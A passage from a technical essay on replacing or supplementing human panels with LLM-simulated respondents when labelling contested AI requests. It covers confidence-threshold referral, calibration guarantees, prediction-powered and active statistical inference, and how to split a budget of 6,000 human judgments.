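Chan and colleagues report 1.47, and rounding explains the difference. The confidence score separated better predictions from worse ones, but not by much. Suppose we count the workers' own answers as having no error. Accepting a random 51.1% of the twins' answers would then have reduced the average error of the whole dataset from 1.22 to 0.62, and choosing them by confidence reduced it to 0.50. Most of the improvement came from asking people half the questions, regardless of how that half was chosen.

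Used as labels, the accepted answers would have an error of 0.97 points on a scale with a range of 6 points, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%. People in the *Twin-2K-500* data scored about 82% against their own earlier answers, and *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) reports that twins of those people scored 75.7% on 68 multiple-choice questions. The accepted answers seem to compare well with those figures, but the questions were different, and Chan and colleagues did not ask their workers the same question twice. Always guessing the midpoint would give an average error of 1.71 points if answers were spread evenly over the scale, and less if they clustered in the middle.

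The average error also doesn't show how often the twins' mistakes change a verdict. Predicting 7 for someone who answered 6 leaves a yes as a yes, but predicting 5 for someone who answered 4 turns a neutral answer into a yes. The published figures are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the mistakes cancelled out in the verdict share or shifted it in one direction. An error of 0.97 might be fine for estimating a group's opinion, but it seems too large for recording a particular person's.

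The workers mostly liked the idea of the twin. About 61% said its answers often matched their own, and 70.5% named automating tasks as a key benefit. But only 5.7% trusted it fully, 25% did not trust it at all, and 42% wanted to monitor its decisions. In separate interviews with five workers, some were happy to hand over repetitive questions but wanted to keep the ones that take thought.

The four social scientists interviewed were more sceptical. One doubted that twins could handle morally ambiguous topics, and thought they might work for yes-or-no tasks but not for scales where small differences matter. Another wanted a system that was "95% accurate, for everyone" rather than 99% for some people and 89% for others. A third called hybrids "the worst of both worlds", arguing that if twins can do a task reliably, researchers could leave the whole task to AI.

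Referral is useful when a task contains both reliable and unreliable questions and the confidence score can separate them. That objection would be decisive if every task were entirely one or the other. In this experiment the score separated them only modestly, so the objection is partly right. Each worker also had to answer 77 questions to train a twin that then saved about 22 answers. A twin that answered hundreds of questions would save more work than its training took, provided the worker's opinions didn't change in the meantime.

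### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

Chan and colleagues chose the 75% threshold by trial because it gave roughly the best balance between accuracy and coverage, so a similar error rate isn't guaranteed on new questions. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) choose the threshold with a statistical test. Their model decides which of two AI responses, or two summaries, people would prefer. They want its choice to match the human label in at least a set fraction of the cases it decides. The procedure has five steps.

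1. Take five annotators and five earlier choices by each. Put one annotator's choices in the prompt as examples, ask which of two new responses that annotator would prefer, and record the model's probability for each response. Do the same for the other four.
2. Average the probabilities. The response with the higher average is the verdict, and the average is the confidence.
3. Collect a calibration set of about 500 cases that people have also judged.
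4. For a given threshold, count the calibration cases the rule would accept (n) and how many of those verdicts disagree with the human label (k). Then calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.
5. Start from a high threshold and lower it step by step. Keep the last threshold before the bound rises above the tolerated rate, α.

The bound in step 4 is the largest disagreement rate R for which

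P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ,

where δ is the chance of failure that the developer accepts. In other words, the bound is the highest true rate that could still plausibly have produced so few disagreements. The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, at least 1 − α of the accepted verdicts on new cases will match the human label.

Suppose a developer sets both α and δ to 10% and finds the following in a calibration set of 500 cases (the counts are invented):

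| Threshold | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 14 | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% |

At the 0.90 threshold, if the true disagreement rate were exactly 10%, the chance of seeing 14 or fewer disagreements in 200 cases would be 9.3%. That is just under δ, so the threshold passes. One more disagreement would have raised the chance to 14.3% and made the threshold fail. The developer therefore stops at 0.90 and accepts about 40% of cases.

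The observed rate alone is not a reliable basis for accepting the extra cases at 0.85, even though it is also below 10% there. Jung and colleagues tested relying on the observed rate alone over 1,000 random splits of a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement. With GPT-4, this met the target in only 47.5% of splits. The full procedure, which used three models in turn, met it in 90.8% of splits and accepted 55.7% of cases.

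Simulating annotators also made the confidence scores more accurate. On one set of chatbot responses, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and how often it agreed with people was 0.217 with plain token probabilities and 0.095 with simulated annotators. But when the researchers replaced the annotators' choices in the prompts with random ones, the gap still fell to 0.113. So most of the gain seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from information about what particular people prefer.

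### When the guarantee can fail

The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tried a mild violation, calibrating on responses from some chatbots and testing on responses from others. They still met each target in more than 90% of runs, but the users' questions came from the same source in both calibration and testing. A developer who calibrates on medical requests and then receives requests about election advertising can't rely on the guarantee or on this result.

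The guarantee is also an average over the accepted cases. An overall error of 5% could be 1% on one topic and 11% on another. The researcher who wanted 95% for everyone objected to this. Calibrating each topic separately would solve the problem, but each topic would need its own calibration set. With α and δ at 10%, a topic needs 22 accepted cases to bring the bound below 10%, even with no errors.

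Even without a change of source, the procedure did badly in a retest. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran it on four datasets with two different sequences of models. It should have reached 85% agreement in at least 90% of runs, but it met that standard in only two of the eight settings. The share of runs that reached 85% ranged from 37% to 91%. The worst results, 37% and 47%, were on a set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, which is probably the closest of the four datasets to contested requests. A confidence score trained on human labels raised those two figures only to 43% and 52%.

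Jin and colleagues blame confidence scores, because higher confidence doesn't reliably mean fewer errors. This explanation seems incomplete, because testing thresholds in a fixed order should protect the guarantee even then. The procedure can end up at a bad threshold only if it first wrongly passes the highest bad one, which has at most a δ chance of happening. One possible cause is how the starting threshold is chosen. Very few calibration cases qualify at the highest thresholds, so someone has to decide where to begin, and deciding after looking at the results voids the guarantee. Whatever the cause, a developer should test the whole procedure on repeated random splits of their own calibration cases before relying on it.

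Confidence is a less reliable guide to agreement when the model chooses among more than two options. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, compared pairs of confidence thresholds to see how often the higher one came with lower agreement. For one large model judging summaries, this happened in 14% of pairs with five candidates and 34% with 20. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence did not predict agreement at all. They propose having the model make a shortlist first and then choose from it. This method assumes that each case has exactly one response that people prefer, which may not be true of a divided public.

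For a fixed batch of cases, Candès and colleagues avoid assumptions about new cases by drawing the calibration cases at random from the batch itself. In the running example, the developer would have people judge a random sample of the 1,000 cases, use their verdicts to bound the error that each threshold would leave in the whole batch, and refer every case below the chosen threshold. With a limit of 5% errors in the whole batch, this method kept the error within the limit on all three text tasks but saved only 14% to 28% of the human labels. The next batch would need a fresh sample.

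Cases that arrive one at a time need a different method. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), on labelling cells in pathology slides, notes that calibrated methods work only if errors in the labelled data are representative of errors in new samples, and adds randomised expert review. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) adjust the confidence threshold as errors are found. Each error that a person finds below the threshold lowers it slightly, and each error that a random check finds above it raises it by much more. Over time, the share of simulator errors that escape review settles near the target, regardless of the cases or the quality of the confidence score.

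The catch is that settling takes a lot of errors. The expected share of errors that escape is within

(1/η + 1/γ) / (number of simulator errors)

of the target, where η is the size of the threshold's steps and γ is the rate of random checks. If both are 0.1 and the simulator makes 200 errors, the share could still be 10 percentage points off. The method suits a developer with a steady stream of cases better than one with a single batch of 1,000. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the human reviewer is always right.

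These methods limit different error rates, so their percentages are not comparable. Suppose a simulator is wrong on 200 of 1,000 cases, and a rule accepts 400 of its verdicts, 40 of them wrong. *Trust or Escalate* limits the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, which is 10% here. Candès and colleagues limit wrong accepted verdicts as a share of the whole batch, which is 4%. Gibbs and colleagues limit the share of the simulator's errors that escape review, which is 20%. A developer who accepts simulated verdicts as labels should probably look at the first figure, because the other 600 cases don't make the accepted verdicts more reliable.

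### Agreement when people disagree

A guarantee of agreement with people also depends on whose labels are used to measure agreement. Jung and colleagues use the majority label where a case has several human labels, but two of their three datasets have only one label per case, so the model has to match a single person. When people disagree on a case, even a perfect prediction of the majority will often miss that person's answer. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example in which human experts choose a label with probability 3/5. Another expert matches that label about as often, which is not much better than the one in two achieved by guessing.

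Small panels have a similar problem. If five people from a public divided 60 to 40 judge a case, their majority will be wrong about 32% of the time. If the simulator predicted the public's majority correctly in those cases, the calibration procedure would still count its predictions as errors and raise the threshold to avoid them. The developer would then refer more cases without getting better labels. In the running example, a calibration set of 500 cases with six people each would use half the budget of 6,000 judgments, and its labels would still be unreliable on close cases.

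Such threshold rules also tend to refer cases on which people disagree. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 90% of the judges chose the majority response on cases the system accepted, compared with 82% on cases it declined. This is reassuring if the purpose is to avoid unreliable verdicts, but it also means some referrals will be wasted on panel splits that the simulator had predicted correctly.

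Limiting the error in the verdict share would often make more sense. The method of Candès and colleagues allows this because it handles numerical labels as well as categories. When they used it for sentiment scores between 0 and 1, they could accept about a third of the model's scores while keeping the average squared error under 0.01. But the human share must be accurate enough to serve as a label. If the public is evenly divided, sampling six people gives a squared error of about 0.04, and reducing that to 0.01 requires 25 people.

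### Trying a better simulator first

Before referring a doubtful case to people, the developer can try a stronger simulator or give the current one more information. In *Trust or Escalate*, a small model judges each case first, and a larger one takes over only if the small model's confidence is below a threshold. Each model has its own threshold, calibrated on the cases the earlier models declined. With three models and an overall failure chance of 10%, each threshold is allowed a third of that chance. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement, the system accepted 63% of cases and needed GPT-4 for fewer than a fifth of them.

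That arrangement mainly saves computing costs, which are small next to the cost of a human panel. A second simulator would matter more here if it could settle cases that would otherwise go to people. Candès and colleagues found a large effect of this kind on the political-bias task. Within a 5% error limit, GPT-4o alone reduced the number of human labels needed by 14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone reduced it by 8%. A system that learned which model to use for each article reduced it by 42%. That system also learned a new confidence score from human labels, so the second model may not account for all of the improvement.

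Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Effective and Efficient LLM Social Survey Simulation*, built a system called E2Sim that chooses both the model and the amount of information. For each person and question, it can use a smaller or a larger model and include zero, one, three or five of the person's most relevant earlier answers. To train it, the researchers ran all eight combinations on 16,000 recorded answers from each of four social surveys and scored each combination as

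accuracy − 0.05 × cost,

with cost measured relative to the most expensive request. A small language model learned to predict these scores, and E2Sim runs the combination with the highest predicted score.

The best combination varied considerably between requests. On 2,000 requests from the General Social Survey, using five earlier answers instead of none changed which model did better in 20.8% of cases. Choosing a combination for each request improved accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points over the best single combination, but it also cut costs by 10% to 55%. With a different larger model, the accuracy gain ranged from almost nothing to 2.1 points.

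Information about the person made a much bigger difference. On the American National Election Studies, the best fixed choice scored 44.8% with no earlier answers, 61.9% when allowed one, and 65.5% when allowed up to five. E2Sim then reached 68.8%. A developer with a doubtful case should therefore look for relevant earlier answers from the panelists before paying for a larger model.

E2Sim always returns an answer and never refers a case to a person. It also picks one combination in advance and doesn't try another if the first looks doubtful. A developer could make it refer a case to people when no combination has a high enough predicted accuracy, but the training data would be a problem. The 16,000 recorded answers used for each survey are nearly three times the whole panel budget in the running example, and there is no comparable archive for contested AI requests.

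### Cases that go to people whatever the confidence

Some cases may deserve a human panel even when the simulator is confident. One reason is that the cost of a mistake varies. If c is the probability that the simulated verdict is right, L is the cost of a wrong verdict and h is the cost of asking the panel, then asking is worthwhile when

(1 − c) × L > h,

assuming that the panel gets the answer right. If a mistake costs ten times as much as a panel, the developer should refer cases below 90% confidence. If it costs a thousand times as much, the cut-off is 99.9%, and simulator confidence is nowhere near accurate enough to support a distinction that fine. In the text-labelling results above, between 3% and 13% of labels with over 95% confidence were wrong. For very costly mistakes, the threshold rule therefore turns into a rule of always asking.

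A developer might also send human panels the kinds of question on which simulators are known to be one-sided. On one question in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 99.9% of the digital twins made a rough estimate, the recommended choice, compared with 59.4% of the people they imitated. Simulators may well show the same pattern on a contested request when one answer sounds more responsible. If the simulator is nearly certain, raising the confidence threshold won't catch these cases.

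The argument from legitimacy applies even when the simulation is accurate. If a developer says that the public's views shaped how an AI system handles questions about abortion or elections, people may reasonably expect that somebody asked them. A correct prediction of their answers gives them no chance to object, change their minds or raise a new consideration. Li and colleagues, who built E2Sim, write that simulated responses should not be treated as substitutes for informed responses from real individuals.

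The main argument against mandatory referral is that it uses too many human judgments. Sending 100 sensitive cases to 50 people each would use 5,000 of the 6,000 judgments in the running example, including many on cases where the simulator was right. Using smaller panels would defeat the purpose, because a panel of six may well be less accurate than the simulator on a divided case. It is also not obvious that six verdicts make a decision legitimate. Even a panel of 300 leaves out almost everyone affected, so its legitimacy has to come from how the developer recruited it and what it was free to discuss. The developer might also define "sensitive" to suit itself, sending people the cases that look good in public and simulating the ones that affect its business.

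A short list of cases that must go to human panels seems worth having if the developer publishes the criteria in advance and assigns enough people to each case to get a meaningful answer. The developer should leave these cases out when calibrating the threshold, because the threshold will never decide them. If they happen to be easy for the simulator, including them would make the rule look safer than it is on the cases it does decide.

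## Selecting cases by chance so that simulated results can be corrected

Under threshold referral, people never judge the cases that the simulator is confident about. Suppose the simulator in the running example is confident about 800 of the 1,000 cases, and the developer refers the other 200. If the simulator overstates public approval by 5 points on each of the 800, the average for the whole batch will be 4 points too high, and nothing in the developer's data will show the error. The human answers on the 200 referred cases don't help, because the developer picked those cases for being unlike the rest. A calibration set gives some protection, but only if the new cases resemble the ones in it.

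The developer can avoid this by choosing cases partly at random. Every case gets a selection probability, a known chance above zero of going to the human panel. Doubtful cases can have a higher probability than confident ones. Some confident cases will then still reach the panel, and the simulator's errors on them are evidence about its errors on the confident cases the panel didn't judge.

This correction works best for averages. A developer might want to know what share of the public finds the system's responses acceptable, averaged over all the cases, or whether a new version of the system does better than the old one.

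### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference starts from a simple identity. If Y is the human verdict share on a case and f is the simulated one, then

average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f).

The developer can calculate the average of f exactly, because every case has a simulated verdict share. The average of (Y − f) is the simulator's average error, and a random sample of cases judged by people is enough to estimate it. With N cases in total and n in the sample, the estimate is

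(1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f),

where the first sum runs over all N cases and the second over the n judged ones.

Suppose simulated approval averages 62%, and on 100 randomly chosen cases the human panel's approval averages 4 points lower than the simulator predicted. The corrected estimate is 58%. The developer doesn't need to know why the simulator overestimates approval, or to assume that it is accurate. A bad simulator makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

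Correcting the simulated results can give a much more precise estimate than averaging the 100 human shares alone. The standard error of the human average depends on how much approval varies from case to case, while that of the corrected estimate depends on how much the simulator's error varies. If approval has a standard deviation of 25 points across cases and the simulator's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is about 2.5 points for the human average and 1 point for the corrected estimate. If the error varied more than approval, the developer would do better to ignore the simulator.

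### Giving each case its own probability

Prediction-powered inference gives every case the same chance of selection. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the chance differ between cases. The developer in effect tosses a weighted coin for each case, which sends it to the panel with probability π. Let ξ be 1 if the case goes to the panel and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is then

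(1/N) Σ [ f + (Y − f) × ξ/π ].

Dividing by π, a case's chance of selection, makes up for the unequal chances. A selected case that had a 1 in 4 chance counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar cases that were not selected.

Take a case with simulated approval of 70%, true approval of 50% and a selection probability of 0.25. Three times in four nobody judges it, and it contributes 0.70 to the sum. One time in four the panel judges it, and it contributes 0.70 − 0.20/0.25 = −0.10. Its average contribution is

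0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × (−0.10) = 0.50,

which is the true share. The same thing happens with any probability above zero, however wrong the simulated share is. With a probability of zero, the case would always contribute 0.70 and its error would stay in the average. A hard threshold gives every case a probability of either one or zero, so it leaves in every error on the accepted cases.

Coin tosses don't select an exact number of cases. With an expected total of 100 out of 1,000, the actual number has a standard deviation of about 9. A developer who must not exceed 6,000 judgments can set the expected total a little lower, or draw a fixed number of cases at random from each group.

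### A correct average can contain wrong labels

The −0.10 in the example makes sense only as one contribution to an average over many cases. The developer can't use it as a label, because a verdict share can't be negative. The roughly 900 cases that the panel doesn't judge keep their simulated shares.

Suppose the simulator overstates approval by 20 points on half of the cases and understates it by 20 points on the other half. Every simulated share is then wrong, even though the average is right without a correction. If the developer uses the simulated majorities to set defaults, many of the closer cases will get the wrong default. Shifting every simulated share by the average error helps when the errors are similar across cases, but it introduces errors into any shares that were already accurate.

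The developer can use the same method to estimate how many labels are wrong, by averaging a value that is 1 if the simulated majority differs from the human one and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the human panel judges 50 of the 800 confident cases, chosen at random, and finds that the simulated majority is wrong in three. At that rate of 6%, about 48 of the 800 would be wrong, with a 95% interval from roughly 10 to 130. However, the developer can correct only the three wrong labels that the panel found.

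### Choosing the probabilities

Any set of probabilities above zero gives the right average in expectation, but some sets give much noisier estimates than others. For a fixed batch of cases, Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, give the variance as

(1/N²) Σ (1/π − 1) × (Y − f)².

A case adds a lot of variance if the simulator's error on it is large and its selection probability, π, is small. Raising π slightly on one case reduces the variance in proportion to (error/π)². With a fixed budget, the developer can therefore reduce the variance by moving probability from cases where error/π is low to cases where it is high, until the ratio is the same for every case. The best selection probability is thus proportional to the expected size of the error, as Zrnic and Candès show. A case with four times the expected error should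 have four times the probability, even though variance grows with the square of the error.

In the running example, the budget of 6,000 judgments pays for 60 people on each of 100 cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the resulting verdict shares as exact. (Each would really have a standard error of up to 6.5 points, and *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* deals with how many people to ask about each question.) Suppose the simulator's typical error is 0.20 on the 200 doubtful cases and 0.05 on the 800 confident ones. Uniform selection gives every case a probability of 0.10. Selection proportional to error gives the doubtful cases 0.25 and the confident ones 0.0625, so the panel can expect to judge 50 of each. Leaving out the factor 1/N², the variances are

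uniform: 200 × 9 × 0.20² + 800 × 9 × 0.05² = 72 + 18 = 90

proportional: 200 × 3 × 0.20² + 800 × 15 × 0.05² = 24 + 30 = 54.

The proportional plan cuts the variance by 40%, and the standard error of average approval falls from 0.95 to 0.73 points.

Suppose the simulator is overconfident, and its typical error on the confident cases is also 0.20. The same plan then raises the variance by 40%, from 360 to 504. The table also shows two other plans with the same expected total of 100 cases.

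| Plan | Probability, doubtful cases | Probability, confident cases | Variance if confident cases have error 0.05 | Variance if they have error 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90 | 360 |
| Proportional to expected error | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 54 | 504 |
| Halfway between those two | 0.175 | 0.081 | 60 | 400 |
| Nearly a threshold | 0.45 | 0.0125 | 168 | 2,538 |

The last plan spends 90% of the panel's time on doubtful cases. It does worse than uniform selection even when the simulator's confidence is justified, because each confident case that the panel judges has to represent 80. If the confidence is misplaced, the standard error is about 5 points. The halfway plan looks like the best choice for a developer who isn't sure whether the confidence is justified. It keeps most of the gain, a cut of 33% instead of 40%, and reduces the possible loss from 40% to 11%.

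These percentages apply to the average over this batch. If the developer wants to generalise to all the requests that users might make, the estimate is less certain because the batch is only a sample of them, and no selection rule can reduce that added uncertainty. If approval has a standard deviation of 25 points across cases, the 40% cut in variance becomes 24%.

### Guessing where the errors are

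The developer doesn't know the simulator's errors in advance, so the selection probabilities have to come from a doubt score. For yes-or-no answers, Zrnic and Candès use twice the smaller of the model's two probabilities, which is highest when the model gives each answer 50%. For numerical answers, they train a second model on past data to predict the size of the first model's error.

The yes-or-no score makes sense when each label is one person's answer, because nobody can reliably predict an answer that is equally likely to go either way. For verdict shares, the score would favour ties even when the simulator had predicted them correctly, so a developer should instead use past cases to predict the size of the error. If there are too few past cases, disagreement between different simulators' predicted shares seems a reasonable substitute, though Zrnic and Candès didn't test it.

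In their main test with opinion data, Zrnic and Candès used a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election to estimate how many people approved of Joe Biden's political messaging, and of Donald Trump's. They trained a conventional machine-learning model on half of the respondents to predict approval from age, gender, education, party and other background information. They then hid the other half's answers and compared three ways of using a limited number of them. To reach the same precision, selection by doubt needed about 25% fewer answers than uniform selection with the same predictions. Compared with using human answers alone, it needed over 85% fewer for Biden and over 70% fewer for Trump.

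Most of the reduction in human answers therefore came from the predictions, not from selection by doubt. In the Biden case, a survey that needed 1,000 answers without predictions would need about 200 with predictions and uniform selection, and about 150 with predictions and selection by doubt. The question was also easy to predict, like the party-political ones on which Verasight's synthetic poll did best. Contested requests to an AI system don't divide people as clearly by party, so the reduction for a developer would probably be smaller.

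Selection by doubt helps only to the extent that errors are unequal and the doubt score identifies where they are larger. If every case had the same expected error, uniform selection would be best. In another test by Zrnic and Candès, on the relationship between age and income in census data, selection by doubt needed over 60% fewer labels than uniform selection.

The Pew result also seems to hold when respondents are less cooperative. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) repeats the experiment with strategic labellers, who respond to incentives rather than always answering correctly. After a correction for the resulting bias, selection by doubt still gave narrower confidence intervals than uniform selection.

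### When the doubt score is wrong

Zrnic and Candès also ran the Pew experiment with a model trained on only 10 answers. This time selection by doubt did worse than uniform selection, for the same reason as in the running example. Their reported savings imply it needed about 17% more answers for the same precision. When a model is wrongly confident about a case, the case gets a small selection probability, and if the coin selects it, the formula multiplies a large error by a large weight.

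Retraining the model after every 100 answers fixed this, and the method then needed 30% to 35% fewer answers than uniform selection. The estimate stays valid as the model and the probabilities change, as long as the developer sets each case's prediction and probability before seeing the human answer. In this version the cases come up in a fixed order. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) develops a version where the developer chooses which answers to collect as the model learns.

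A simpler protection is to mix in some uniform selection. Zrnic and Candès recommend setting

π = (1 − τ) × doubt-based probability + τ × uniform probability,

with τ between 0 and 1. They choose τ from past data where they have some, and otherwise use 0.5 when the model is learning as it goes. This is the halfway plan in the table. It also sets a minimum. With τ at 0.5 and a uniform probability of 0.10, no case can have a probability below 0.05, so no error gets a weight above 20.

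A fixed mix relies on a guess about how far to trust the doubt score. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use data to choose the mix instead.

1. People label an initial set of cases, which counts towards the budget. The developer uses these labels to train a model that estimates the squared error on every other case.
2. The developer considers a range of plans between doubt-based and uniform selection, all with the same expected number of labels. Li and colleagues recommend multiplying the doubt-based probability to the power 1 − ρ by the uniform probability to the power ρ, and rescaling to fit the budget. Doubt-based selection has ρ = 0 and uniform selection has ρ = 1.
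3. For each plan, the developer calculates the largest variance that could result if the error estimates were off by up to a set amount, and picks the plan for which this worst case is smallest.

The worst case in step 3 matters because developers often set the doubt-based probabilities in proportion to the same error estimates. If they compared plans using those estimates without allowing for mistakes in them, the doubt-based plan would always come out best. They set the allowance by cross-validation, which checks the estimates against labelled cases held out of training. When the estimates are poor, the allowance tends to be large and the chosen plan is close to uniform.

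Li and colleagues tested this on the Pew question about Biden's messaging, using a small neural network as the predictor. When the network had little training data, doubt-based selection was less precise than uniform selection, and its precision varied much more between runs. Robust sampling did better than both. In a second set of runs, they varied the amount of initial data for estimating the errors. Doubt-based selection again did worse than uniform selection when there was little data, but overtook it as the data grew. Robust sampling was never worse than either, and it moved from nearly uniform towards doubt-based selection as the error estimates improved.

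Li and colleagues constructed an artificial example in which the error estimates were half as large as they should be in one region of the data and too large elsewhere. With a budget of 1,400 labels, doubt-based selection was as precise as uniform selection with 1,213 labels, and robust sampling was as precise as uniform selection with 1,491. The gain from robust sampling is modest here, and its main benefit is avoiding the loss of precision from doubt-based selection.

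They also used GPT-4o's stated confidence to select texts for human labelling, in tasks on political bias, politeness and misinformation. This is closer to what a developer with a simulated panel would do. Selecting directly by confidence often gave wide confidence intervals, because the model was overconfident and some texts had a tiny chance of being selected. Robust sampling was essentially never worse than either alternative. However, its theoretical guarantee holds only for large samples, and it is sensitive to how the developer sets the allowance for mistakes.

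### Learning the selection rule

OPAL, the method of Ma and Candès, replaces the mix with a smooth function that turns scores into selection probabilities. The developer gives each case a doubt score, and OPAL learns the function that gives the lowest estimated variance, subject to the budget and to no probability exceeding one. Because the function is smooth, cases with similar scores get similar probabilities, so one badly wrong score can't produce an extreme probability on its own. The probability doesn't have to rise with the score. If the simulator made as many mistakes at 95% confidence as at 80% in past data, the function can be flat over that range.

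Ma and Candès also tailor the selection to the quantity the developer wants to estimate, which matters for comparisons between groups. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the public is less satisfied with responses to medical requests than with responses to political ones, and only 50 of the 1,000 cases are medical. The best plan for estimating the overall average would send the panel only a handful of medical cases, too few for the comparison. OPAL would give medical cases higher probabilities of selection.

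One experiment used 2,300 news headlines about global warming, with a language model's labels and stated confidence. It tested whether headlines with words such as "expert" and "renowned" expressed agreement that global warming is a serious concern more often than headlines without them. OPAL was the most precise method at every budget, from 20% to 50% of the headlines. OPAL with a curve fixed in advance did better than selection proportional to doubt with continual updating.

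In another experiment, a weak predictor contributed little. Ma and Candès used an image classifier to help estimate how much more common one subtype of breast cancer was among Black women than among white women. The classifier was about 80% accurate overall but missed many cases of the subtype. An equal mix of uniform selection and selection proportional to doubt was only about as precise as using the human labels alone. In a simulation with a poor predictor, uniform selection and selection proportional to doubt both did worse than human labels alone, while OPAL did better.

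A developer can guard against a bad simulator by giving its predictions less weight. Ma and Candès replace f with λ × f in both places it appears in the estimate, and choose the λ that minimises the estimated variance. The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ. At λ = 1 it is the estimate of Zrnic and Candès, and at λ = 0 it uses only human answers. Tuning λ requires no new labels, so it seems worth doing under any selection rule.

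Fitting a curve that relates stated confidence to error is harder to justify with a small budget. In the headline experiment, Ma and Candès set aside 200 labelled headlines to learn this relationship. The developer in the running example gets human verdict shares on only 100 cases and would have to use some of them to fit the curve. Unless there are past cases to learn from, an even mix of doubt-based and uniform selection is probably good enough.

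### A comparison on 37 annotation tasks

All the evidence so far comes from people who developed these methods. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested several of these methods in a broader study of how often language-model labels lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They took 37 text-annotation tasks from published social science, labelled the texts with 18 models, and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Without human labels, even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time.

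They then added between 25 and 1,000 human labels, chosen in one of three ways:

- Random sampling gave every text the same chance.
- Low-confidence sampling took the texts on which the model stated the lowest confidence.
- Active sampling trained a model to predict labelling errors and selected texts in proportion to the predicted error, with 10% uniform selection mixed in.

The choice between the three made very little difference. How researchers used the human labels mattered much more. When they replaced the model's labels with the human ones and kept the model's labels for all the other texts, they found an effect in 30% to 38% of the cases where none existed, compared with the usual standard of 5%. Active sampling combined with a correction like that of Zrnic and Candès brought the rate down to that standard with as few as 100 human labels. But corrected estimates have wider margins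 of error, and they missed real effects far more often, by up to 60 percentage points.

The small effect of the sampling method doesn't necessarily contradict the Pew result. Saving 25% of the labels is equivalent to narrowing the confidence interval by about 13% with the same number of labels, which will seldom change whether a result is statistically significant. Baumann and colleagues also found that the models' stated confidence was not very well calibrated, so the selection methods had less useful information.

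Their finding that human labels alone often did better than any combination with model labels is harder to explain. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than with any of the corrected methods. A correction that can reduce the weight on the model's labels to zero should in theory do about as well as human labels alone, but it has to estimate that weight from the same small sample, which may partly explain the result. A developer should also calculate the human-only estimate, and be suspicious if the corrected one isn't clearly more precise.

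The three sampling methods also aren't equally safe, even though their results were similar. Low-confidence sampling gives every text above its cut-off zero probability of being selected, so, as with a hard threshold, no correction can recover the errors on those texts. Good average performance on these 37 tasks doesn't guarantee good performance on other cases.

The study also provides little evidence about contested cases, because Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which annotators disagreed. Selecting cases by low confidence could waste the human panel's time on contested requests where the simulated panel correctly predicted a tie. Random selection doesn't favour such cases, so the developer has a reason to rely on it heavily until they have checked the doubt score against the share of people who gave each verdict.

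## Dividing panel time among cases and people

The developer could collect 6,000 judgments by asking 60 people about each of 100 cases, ten people about each of 600, or 100 people about each of 60.

### How many people per case

The table shows what can be learned from 6,000 judgments. Standard errors are in percentage points. The fifth column gives the chance that the panel's majority matches the public's when the public is divided 60 to 40, with ties broken by a coin toss. The last column gives the standard error for average approval over all 1,000 cases, corrected by prediction-powered inference, assuming that the simulator's error has a standard deviation of 10 points across cases.

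| People per case | Cases judged | Standard error, 50–50 split | Standard error, 80–20 split | Right majority, 60–40 split | Standard error of batch average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 20.4 | 16.3 | 68% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 600 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 73% | 0.61 |
| 30 | 200 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 86% | 0.84 |
| 100 | 60 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 98% | 1.37 |

A developer who sets a default for each case needs a fairly large group of people. Ten people pick the wrong majority more than a quarter of the time on a 60–40 case, so asking them makes sense only if the simulator is wrong more often than that on similar cases. Thirty people are just about enough to tell a 70–30 split from a tie.

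For the batch average, it is better to spread the judgments thinly. If people judge N of the 1,000 cases, with K people on each, the variance of the corrected average is

(1 − N/1,000) × S²/N + V/(N × K),

where S is the standard deviation of the simulator's error and V is the average of p(1 − p) over the cases (0.18 in the table). The budget fixes N × K at 6,000, so the second part stays the same however the developer divides the judgments. The first part shrinks as N grows and disappears when people judge every case.

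Research on AI evaluation supports both rating more cases and collecting more ratings per case, for different purposes. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that repeated studies rank the same systems more consistently with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that comparisons of two AI models can be more reproducible with as many as 100 responses per item than with fewer responses on more items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the best division depends on the objective.

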